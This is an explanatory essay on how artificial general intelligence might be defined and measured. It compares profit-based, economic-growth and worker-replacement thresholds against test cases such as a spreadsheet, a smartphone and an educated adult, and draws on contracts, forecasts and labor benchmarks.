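# Capability thresholds for artificial general intelligence: definitions, measures and what they let in

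## Thresholds for general intelligence and the cases they must sort

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, but people don't agree on the details. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the common definition, which is a hypothetical system that matches or beats people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It then lists several other definitions that differ from this one and from each other. People still write forecasts, contracts and safety policies that depend on when AGI arrives, so they need a threshold, meaning a stated condition that a system either meets or does not.

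Some proposed conditions are loose enough that a spreadsheet or a smartphone might meet them. A workable threshold has to exclude ordinary productivity tools without also excluding people.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each set off a runaway arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind almost anywhere in industry or the military. His examples included organizing a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He did not require the systems to be conscious or copied from the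 brain's design. He focused on replacement because people limited the scale of industry and war by getting tired, making mistakes and resisting futile orders.

The term in its present use came by another route. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only years later. (The dates are a little shaky. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind with Legg among its authors, put the suggestion in 2001 and the book in 2007, where Goertzel has 2005.)

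That book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, used the term differently from Gubrud, so AGI had two meanings before most people had heard of it. As Burnell and colleagues quote the book, AGI meant systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones. A machine that could do any human job without any self-understanding would meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's.

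The book's editors and their colleagues did agree on what they opposed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was the standard example. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, considers the new label a pejorative that sorted researchers into those with serious aims and everyone else, even though the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field.

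The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in the same article and denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. She points out that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly but plan badly. Goertzel partly agrees, writing that every real system has limits but some are still more general than others. A threshold probably needs no more than that, since it marks a point on a scale and does not require any system to reach the end.

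The meaning of AGI has also narrowed. Gubrud's early examples included physical work. According to Mitchell, once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks and kept only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Capability, generality, autonomy and impact

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Several separate ideas sit in that one phrase. Outperforming humans is a matter of capability, which is how well a system performs a given kind of task. "Most" is about generality, or how many different kinds of task it performs well. "Highly autonomous" concerns autonomy: how much of a task the system carries out without a person directing or correcting it. And "economically valuable" leans toward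 impact, which is what a system changes in the world once people use it, such as profit, output or employment. (Strictly, the phrase only selects which tasks count. A system could be able to do all of them and sit unused.)

Researchers who study AI agents, systems that act toward a goal with limited supervision, already distinguish some of these properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use separate scales for autonomy, generality, efficacy and goal complexity. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define autonomy as operation without external guidance and distinguish it from learning and goal-directed behavior.

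Everyday products show how far the four can come apart:

- **Capability alone.** A player sets up a position on an analysis board, and a chess engine returns a better move than a grandmaster would find. It does one kind of task, it waits for a person at every step, and the economy would hardly notice if it vanished. (Let the same engine play a whole match and it gains autonomy, though only within chess.)
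- **Generality alone.** Imagine a small language model that a student trains and never releases. It translates, summarizes, answers history questions and writes short programs, all of them passably and none as well as a professional would, with one reply per request. The separation is imperfect here, because a system that did many things hopelessly would not count as general. Generality always brings a little capability with it.
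- **Autonomy alone.** A sprinkler timer waters a lawn all summer without anyone touching it.
- **Impact alone.** The electric motor transformed manufacturing and has no cognitive ability whatever.

The motor also shows that a technology's impact depends on what people do with it as well as on what it can do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, cite work showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. The RAND researchers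 add that the gap could be much shorter for software, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

### What a threshold is for

A forecast needs a rule for deciding whether it came true, and the choice of rule can change the predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later, though a casual reader might take the two conditions for the same thing.

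Thresholds can also trigger contractual rights and legal duties. A contract can make one party's rights depend on whether AGI exists, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that a profit-based threshold of this kind changes the incentives of the companies involved even while the technology stays the same. Under the European rules reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so counts as posing systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). A more modest use of thresholds is to compare systems. If one system has met a sensible condition and another has not, people know something about how the two differ.

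A threshold for AGI can wrongly admit a spreadsheet, or it can set a test of human-level ability that a competent adult fails. How serious each kind of error is depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a definition meant to trigger protective action early can rationally tolerate false alarms, while one that settles public claims and contracts cannot. A definition that only gives people a shared vocabulary can be vague. This seems right, but even a definition meant to trigger early action can admit too much. A safety rule that every smartphone triggers is useless to a very cautious regulator, because it would already have been in force before there was any danger.

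### The test cases

Six cases are enough to expose most of the faults in a definition of AGI. A spreadsheet, a smartphone, a chess engine and a search engine should fail, and a well-educated adult should pass. The sixth case, OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, is disputed because people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

The spreadsheet is included as a case because it raises productivity but computes only what its user lays out. One person with a spreadsheet can do calculations that once took an office full of clerks, so a definition based only on output per worker could wrongly count it as general intelligence.

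The smartphone is a harder case because it is enormously profitable and also covers many tasks. It gives directions, handles banking, edits photographs and plays chess. But it does these things through separate apps, each written for that purpose, and it cannot do a task for which no one has written an app. The example assumes a phone without a chatbot app, because such an app would give access to a large AI model running elsewhere, and whether those models qualify is disputed. For the same reason, the search engine must be the older kind that returns a list of pages without an AI-written answer at the top.

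The search engine tests whether a definition counts access to knowledge as intelligence. It gives access to more facts than any person could read in a lifetime and would do very well on a quiz. The chess engine tests whether extreme strength in one area is enough to meet the threshold. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes narrow AI as human-level or better at a single function, with no ability to adapt to new goals and contexts, and the chess engine fits that description.

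People forget to check definitions against an adult human, a case that rules out more of them than one might expect. Sarma and colleagues, for example, include "top human-expert dominating AI" in their collection of definitions, meaning a system that equals the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. No human has ever done that. The definition is fine as a description of something well above human level, but as a test of human-level intelligence it would exclude every human.

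Gubrud's 1997 definition sorts these cases rather well. Nobody could put a spreadsheet or a chess engine in charge of a mine. The search engine retrieves general knowledge without reasoning with it, and the phone has no app for most of what a factory needs. An adult passes, given time to train for each job. But the definition provides no way to test whether a machine meets it. It doesn't specify how many kinds of work the machine must try, or who decides whether it did them properly. A vague definition can sort the easy cases correctly because everyone already knows the answers when applying it. It helps much less with GPT-6 Astra, because there is no agreed answer for that case.

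"Near-AGI" is a bigger problem because it has no agreed definition at all. *Pathways to AGI* describes commercial models as "hovering on the edge of some early form of AGI capability", but doesn't define that early form or specify how close the models are to it. The essay *Keep the Future Human* treats its categories of AI as points along continuous spectra. A system can be described as near one of those points only after someone has fixed the point and chosen a unit of distance.

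### What a useful threshold needs

A threshold has to be measurable. Aguilera Briones finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. An adjudicator also has to know whether the system must act on its own or only answer prompts well. If a definition leaves these questions open, no result can count as a failure, so none can count as a pass either.

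Researchers usually compare systems by running a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* likens benchmarks to student exams. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so an exam can test a few abilities and indicate how they would do on others. Machines may not follow that pattern, which explains much of the trouble with benchmarks. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine with a good score on the bar exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score can do.

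It also has to be clear whether a benchmark is testing a model or the system built around it. Developers wrap a model in a harness, software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with that gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator. They would still test the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and people use the system as a whole. To account for the harness, they would give the human comparison group the same tools.

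A threshold should also be hard to game. If the questions are public, a system may have seen them during training. Even questions that are not public may be available to a developer. Science News reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had answered more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, and that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its test data while developing the model. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that developers have never seen, in several formats, so that a trick that works on one kind of question does not determine the whole result. Aguilera Briones wants the range of tasks fixed in advance, because a company that picks the tasks after seeing its system's results can make almost any system look general. Benchmarks also become less useful when nobody games them. Leading ones often saturate within two years of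 release, according to Sarma and colleagues, which means that the best systems score near the top and the test can no longer be used to tell them apart.

Outsiders must be able to check the result. For Burnell and colleagues, this means an independent party audits both the tasks and the scores. Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote the criterion, who gains from the verdict and who may revise the rule later. A financial interest is a good reason to have someone else certify the result, even though it does not make the criterion wrong.

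Finally, the condition should relate to why people care about the threshold, which is where the requirements start to conflict. Training compute appeals to regulators because it is a number. But Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude because the same amount of compute can produce quite different capabilities, developers can aim to stay just under the limit, and the figures are often secret. Measured economic effects are much closer to what people worry about, but they appear late. Labor and education ministries can wait for them, but safety regulators cannot, because a dangerous capability can do harm before the system that has it is widely used.

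## Profit and economic impact as thresholds

Some definitions of AGI are based only on a system's economic results, such as how much money it makes or how much growth speeds up once people use it. The best-known one comes from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits.

### The $100 billion clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in 2019, it got a license to sell only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and excluding AGI would have kept the most powerful systems out of an investor's hands. OpenAI said, as quoted by VentureBeat, that the nonprofit's six board members would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover such a system.

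The contract did not originally mention a profit figure. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it used almost the same definition as OpenAI's charter. That definition left much open to legal dispute. The programmer Simon Willison remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that a deal that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition.

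The companies apparently agreed on a more concrete threshold in 2023. They never published the agreement, but the news site The Information described it in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

So the number began as OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, and nobody seems to have chosen it as an estimate of what a generally intelligent machine would earn. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's plans from early 2023 aimed for a $92 billion return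 on its early investments. The clause makes much more sense as a promise that early investors would get their money before OpenAI could cut them off than as a definition of intelligence.

The phrase "the ability to generate" is also ambiguous. OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion in 2025, burned through $8 billion in cash and did not expect to break even until 2030, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026). If the clause required actual profits, AGI could not arrive under the contract until some time in the 2030s, whatever OpenAI's systems could do by then. If the ability was enough, someone would have to forecast the profits, and the parties would again be arguing over a judgment call.

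Before October 2025, OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced that month, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Less also depended on the verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived first. But its license would be exclusive only until AGI, when its share of OpenAI's revenue would also end. Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

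OpenAI's announcement gives no profit figure and no definition of AGI for the expert panel to apply. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that the contractual definition was unchanged, again without publishing it (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the panel would have been assessing the capabilities of AI systems or checking a profit forecast.

They may never have to do either. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's license would become non-exclusive and run through 2032. Microsoft lists the same terms. OpenAI's page doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes the new wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, while *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously calls the wording an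 "apparent reference" to the clause. Willison is probably right, since payments that continue regardless of technological progress don't need an AGI trigger.

After seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft, the two companies with the most money at stake in a definition of AGI, replaced it with calendar dates. This is only weak evidence against the definition, because they had other reasons to renegotiate. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports that the new deal also allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon and Google before a possible public offering.

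### The iPhone counterexample

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, dismiss the $100 billion test in a single sentence. They write that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. Written out in full, the argument goes:

1. If earning a certain amount of money is enough to make something generally intelligent, then everything that earns that amount is generally intelligent.
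2. The iPhone has earned that amount.
3. The iPhone is not generally intelligent.
4. So earning that amount is not enough to make something generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise about the iPhone's earnings needs to specify at least $100 billion, not just "billions". Apple has made close to $100 billion a year in profit for several years, and the iPhone brings in about half of its revenue, so the phone passed that mark long ago.

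Other test cases count just as strongly against a profit threshold. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and it made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 alone. Microsoft's Office software, which includes a spreadsheet, has very probably earned more than that over its lifetime. The chess engine fails, as it should, but only because there isn't much money in chess. The well-educated adult also fails, as would almost anyone else.

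Even if the contract covers only AI systems, which would exclude a phone, narrow AI could still meet the profit threshold. The software that chooses which advertisements people see is AI by any ordinary standard and has earned enormous sums, but it can't do anything else. OpenAI could also reach $100 billion with a fairly limited chatbot if enough people paid for it.

Raising the profit threshold doesn't exclude narrow systems, because there is no amount of money that only a general system could earn. A successful narrow product would just take longer to reach $1 trillion.

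A better defense is that Apple's designers, suppliers and salespeople, along with the programmers who wrote the apps, earned the money, not the iPhone. If the test counts only money that a system makes without people running the business, the phone, the spreadsheet and the search engine all fail. An automated trading program might still pass, so the test would also have to require success in many unrelated lines of business. That version is fairly plausible, but it distinguishes AGI from other systems only by autonomy and generality, and uses profit just to measure success.

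The counterexample refutes any test that counts a system as generally intelligent just for earning a certain amount of profit. It doesn't refute tests that also specify how the system must earn the money, and it doesn't show that a generally intelligent system could be unprofitable.

Profit depends on competition as well as ability. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Roytburg (2026) interviewed for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, thinks that rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave AI companies looking like Uber and Lyft, which make money but much less than Google or Apple. Two companies with equally capable systems might undercut each other until neither made much, while a monopolist with the same system could get rich. A company that gave its system away would earn nothing from it.

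### Jensen Huang's billion-dollar app

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a test that does include autonomy. The test was whether an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Fridman asked whether this was five to 20 years away. Huang replied that it had already happened: "I think we've achieved AGI."

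He then made the test much easier by not requiring the company to last. "You said a billion," he told Fridman, "and you didn't say forever." *From Jensen Huang* quotes his example, in which an AI agent creates "some interesting little app" that a few billion people use for 50 cents each before it disappears. Two billion people paying 50 cents each would produce $1 billion in sales, but Fridman had asked about a company worth $1 billion. Investors don't usually value a business at a full year's sales if it is about to close.

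This version correctly excludes ordinary tools, because neither a spreadsheet nor a phone can start a company, but almost every adult would still fail it. An agent could also pass by luck. In 2014, Flappy Bird, a simple phone game that one programmer had written in a few days, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, while plenty of equally good games attracted few players. If 100,000 agents each release an app and one app succeeds, the agent that made it may be no more capable than the others.

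Huang more or less conceded this later in the same interview when, Kahn reports, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". The remark shows how much of Fridman's question he had dropped, because running a company for decades means surviving bad years and changing plans when the market changes, and a brief fad requires neither. It doesn't show that the agents fall short of human level, since few people could build Nvidia either.

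There is also no confirmed case of an agent doing even the easier thing. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the idea remains "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds a billion-dollar business. (Huang left the test out when he declared AGI again in September 2026.)

### Transformative AI and growth

Another possible threshold is AI's effect on the whole economy, whether or not the AI has general intelligence. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a term for the consequences his organization should prepare for, and he deliberately left open how humanlike the AI would be.

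The threshold easily excludes the spreadsheet, which changed office work but isn't regarded as the start of a new historical era. It also excludes the smartphone, the search engine and the chess engine, at least if the standard is an industrial revolution.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI can still admit a narrow system. An AI that only designs new materials could make solar panels and batteries so cheap that energy costs almost nothing and industry reorganizes around them. That system would be transformative without being general. Karnofsky doesn't consider this a mistake, since a government would need to prepare for such a system anyway. It becomes a mistake only when someone uses "transformative AI" and "AGI" interchangeably.

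"As large as the industrial revolution" is also vague, so some researchers prefer a number. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, used roughly a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30. This is easier to check, but a growth threshold also has to include a claim about what caused the growth, because China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades without AI. National figures can also mislead. Ireland reported growth of about 26 percent in 2015, mostly because multinational companies had moved assets there on paper. World growth would be much harder to distort like that, because assets that move into one country leave another.

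A more basic problem with both versions is that people can confirm only afterwards that the threshold was crossed. In 1798, decades into what historians now call the Industrial Revolution, Thomas Malthus published his argument that population growth would keep most people poor. Economists could use growth figures to reach an answer sooner than historians, but they would still need several years of data to tell a lasting change from a boom.

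Financial markets might give an earlier signal. Halperin, as Roytburg describes, suggests watching real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed the AI executives who talk about 10 percent growth, real rates would be near 10 percent.

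Halperin thinks stock prices are a worse guide. Higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today, so the arrival of AGI could in theory make Nvidia's shares fall.

Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centers, which shows that AI can move interest rates simply because companies borrow to build it. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases and stayed down for weeks. He interprets the fall as investors' disappointment. He may be right, but yields respond to many things. They also reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong and can't confirm that growth has happened.

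### What economic tests can establish

Despite all this, economic tests are harder to fake than exams. Training on leaked questions can raise an exam score, but it won't get millions of customers to keep paying for something that doesn't work. Customers also notice how much supervision a system needs, which a score can leave out. Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it did, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours." A test that checked only the final playlists would record a success, but someone paying for Halperin's time would probably count those three hours against the system.

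Economic thresholds also track what many people care about. A finance minister with no opinion on machine intelligence will still want to know whether economic growth is about to triple.

Sustained profit is good evidence that a system is useful to somebody, and a lasting jump in world growth that economists could trace to AI would show that AI had changed the world. Neither would show how many kinds of task the system could do, or how much of the work people were still doing. Failure to meet these thresholds is even harder to interpret, because a system with no measurable effect on the economy might be incapable, illegal, too expensive or too new.

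## Replacing workers versus assisting them

Another way to exclude ordinary tools is to count as AGI only systems that can take over people's work. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that an AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce. OpenAI's charter includes this idea in its definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Our principles*, the company's head, Altman (2026), kept the mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone but didn't redefine AGI, so people still argue over the charter's 2018 wording.

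### The charter, phrase by phrase

The phrase "highly autonomous" excludes most of the test cases. A spreadsheet needs someone to enter numbers and formulas, and the search engine needs a query. But the charter doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough, so it's unclear whether a system that works alone for a day and then needs an hour of correction would qualify.

"Outperform humans" excludes systems that do a job worse than the people who already do it. Todd takes the whole definition to mean that, for almost any job, an employer would rather hire the AI than a human. This is a sensible reading, and it settles which humans to compare the AI with, because employers choose among people trained for the work. It also makes price matter, since an employer may well choose a slightly worse worker at a hundredth of the wage. The charter describes something that could replace a whole workforce,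 and a well-educated adult falls far short of that, because no one person can outperform surgeons, electricians and translators at their own work.

The requirement of "most economically valuable work" excludes the chess engine. "Most" could mean slightly more than half or, as Todd reads it, nearly all, and an adjudicator could measure it by jobs, hours or wages. The charter doesn't exclude physical work. If work such as cooking, nursing and building makes up a large enough share of paid work, a program without a robot body can't qualify, no matter how clever it is.

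(The plural "systems" is a smaller loophole. Thousands of specialized robots and programs could together do most paid work without any one of them being general.)

In the January 2026 issue of her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra disputes the writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed partly because Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. She thinks people read phrases like "virtually all" in wildly different ways. However, one failed task can't settle how a system does at "most" work, and they had no agreed list of work to check.

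### What happened to bookkeepers

The spreadsheet replaced a lot of work, even though it is supposed to be the clear case of a tool that only assists. Before VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979, a clerk who changed one figure in a paper budget had to recalculate every total that depended on it. The radio program Planet Money reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerk jobs since 1980 and gained about 600,000 accountant jobs.

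Spreadsheets can't explain all of that, because the economy grew and payroll and accounting software spread over the same years. But the pattern makes sense, because once recalculating a budget took almost no effort, managers wanted to know what would happen if rents rose or sales fell, and someone had to decide what to calculate.

A definition that counted any system that replaces workers would include the spreadsheet. Requiring a net loss of jobs would exclude it, but would also exclude a machine that could do everything an accountant does whenever the economy happened to create enough other jobs. The charter excludes the spreadsheet by requiring a system to be "highly autonomous", since an accountant still has to set up the problem and judge the answer.

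### Which year's work counts

In 1800 about three quarters of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines also do most of the spinning, weaving and hauling that occupied many of the rest. If "economically valuable work" meant the work of 1800, machines would already do most of it. Most farm machines still need drivers, so they aren't highly autonomous, but that could change without any advance in general intelligence. Self-driving tractors, automatic looms and driverless trains could eventually meet the charter's definition for the work of 1800, even though they couldn't do office work.

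Updating the list every year creates the opposite problem: the threshold moves away as machines approach it. When machines take over a task, its price usually falls and people move to work that machines can't do, which then makes up more of what the economy pays for. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. AI may be creating new work too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

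A definition based on work therefore needs a dated list of jobs and a rule about new ones. A fixed list is easier to check, but a company could train a system for exactly the jobs on it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the jobs they retrained for. The researchers expect that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without merely being fitted to the test, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs too.

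Someone could check that "probably" by freezing the list of jobs in January 2027, waiting two years, and then trying the system on jobs that have appeared since, with no more training than a new employee would get. This would be slow, but it would show whether the system can learn new jobs or only do those on the list.

### Withdrawing the AI or dismissing the people

Todd suggests treating AI research as automated if progress would slow more when a company stopped using the AI than when it fired all its human researchers. The forecasting group AI Futures uses a similar test for programming, which is met when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

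The test compares two losses. Suppose an organization produces 100 units of output a year with both its people and its machines. The loss from withdrawing the machines is 100 minus what the people could produce alone, and the loss from dismissing the people is 100 minus what the machines could produce alone. Three invented organizations show how it works:

| Organization | Output without machines | Output without people | Loss from withdrawing machines | Loss from dismissing people |
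|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with AI agents | 40 | 70 | 60% | 30% |
| Accounting firm with spreadsheets | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Air freight company | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The lab's AI passes because the lab would lose more without it than without the people. The two losses add up to 90%, and they need not add up to 100%.

The spreadsheet fails even though the firm would lose four fifths of its output without it. No tool that needs an operator can pass, because dismissing the operators would eliminate all output, and no loss can be larger. A later issue of Planned Obsolescence gives farming as a real example. Crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but by 100% without people, because the tractors would sit idle. This test is a big improvement on a profit threshold.

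The air freight company would lose everything without its planes, and also without its pilots. Planes and pilots are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, and in this case neither is any use alone. Todd's condition requires one loss to be larger than the other, so the planes don't meet it. The tie shows only that the company needs both. It doesn't show that planes and pilots contribute equally, or that the planes are halfway to replacing the pilots. Both losses would still be 100% if the planes became twice as fast.

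Cotra's version handles such cases better because it separates three milestones. Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector once removing the people would no longer stop all output. They reach "parity" when they meet Todd's condition, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. The planes haven't reached even adequacy. The lab's AI is past parity, though it would narrowly miss Cotra's earlier standard for full automation of AI research, which requires that firing the technical staff slow progress by less than 25%.

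Chess engines reached supremacy years ago, since a human partner no longer helps them. Passing the test in one kind of work is therefore no evidence of generality, and a threshold for AGI would have to require passes in many unrelated kinds of work.

The answer also depends on how long people wait before measuring the loss. If a city switched off its automatic telephone exchange, calls would stop at once. If it dismissed the technicians, calls would go through for weeks, until enough equipment failed. The exchange would therefore pass the test if the loss were measured over a week, but fail if it were measured over ten years. The period matters for AI too, since Cotra guessed in 2026 that AI agents left to do AI research alone would likely get stuck within weeks.

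No company will dismiss all its researchers to measure how much progress it would lose without them, but the loss from withdrawing AI is easier to estimate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If AI accounts for between half and all of the extra speed, withdrawing it would reduce Anthropic's current progress by roughly 25 to 50%. The loss could be somewhat larger, because researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. Whether the AI passes depends on how much progress Anthropic would lose without its researchers, which remains a guess.

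### How the wording changes forecasts

The 2023 survey is the clearest evidence that people think differently about tasks and jobs. Its median date was 2047 for unaided machines that, in the wording Aguilera Briones gives, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for machines that could do the same for every occupation was 2116.

This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so deployment shouldn't account for the gap.

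A more likely explanation is that respondents pictured something small and well defined when they read "task" and a whole job, including its clients and emergencies, when they read "occupation". Respondents also answered questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before the question about all occupations, which may have strengthened the effect. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same condition in different ways can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, so a 69-year gap is unusually large even for this kind of survey.

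The answers had also changed a lot in a year, from medians of 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 survey as the most recent large one as of early 2026, and its respondents had not seen the agents that now do much of the programming at AI companies. The forecast dates are therefore outdated, but the gap between them is still a good reason to check whether a forecast is about tasks or jobs.

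### Tests of paid work

Aguilera Briones concluded from evidence up to 2025 that no one could judge whether AI met economic definitions of AGI without evidence that it was substituting for labor. Two benchmarks now provide some of that evidence, but they give very different impressions.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses tasks that resemble the work of experienced professionals, such as writing legal briefs and nursing care plans. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals soon after the benchmark came out. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons, and in March 2026 GPT-5.4 did so in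 83%.

Newer scores can be harder to interpret. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a public leaderboard that gives GDPval results as Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Elo ratings rank the models against each other, but they don't show how often a model beats a professional unless the professionals are rated too.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, which Mazeika and colleagues collected mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three human judges compare its work with what the professional delivered. The AI succeeds if most judges think a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good.

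When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Its successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is the more relevant figure if "most economically valuable work" refers to money. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reproduces the November 10 ranking, in which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. GPT-6 Astra, the disputed test case, scored 20.8% in that ranking and on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which helps run the benchmark.

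Some of the early rise came from better harnesses. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, a little less than the median freelancer charged.

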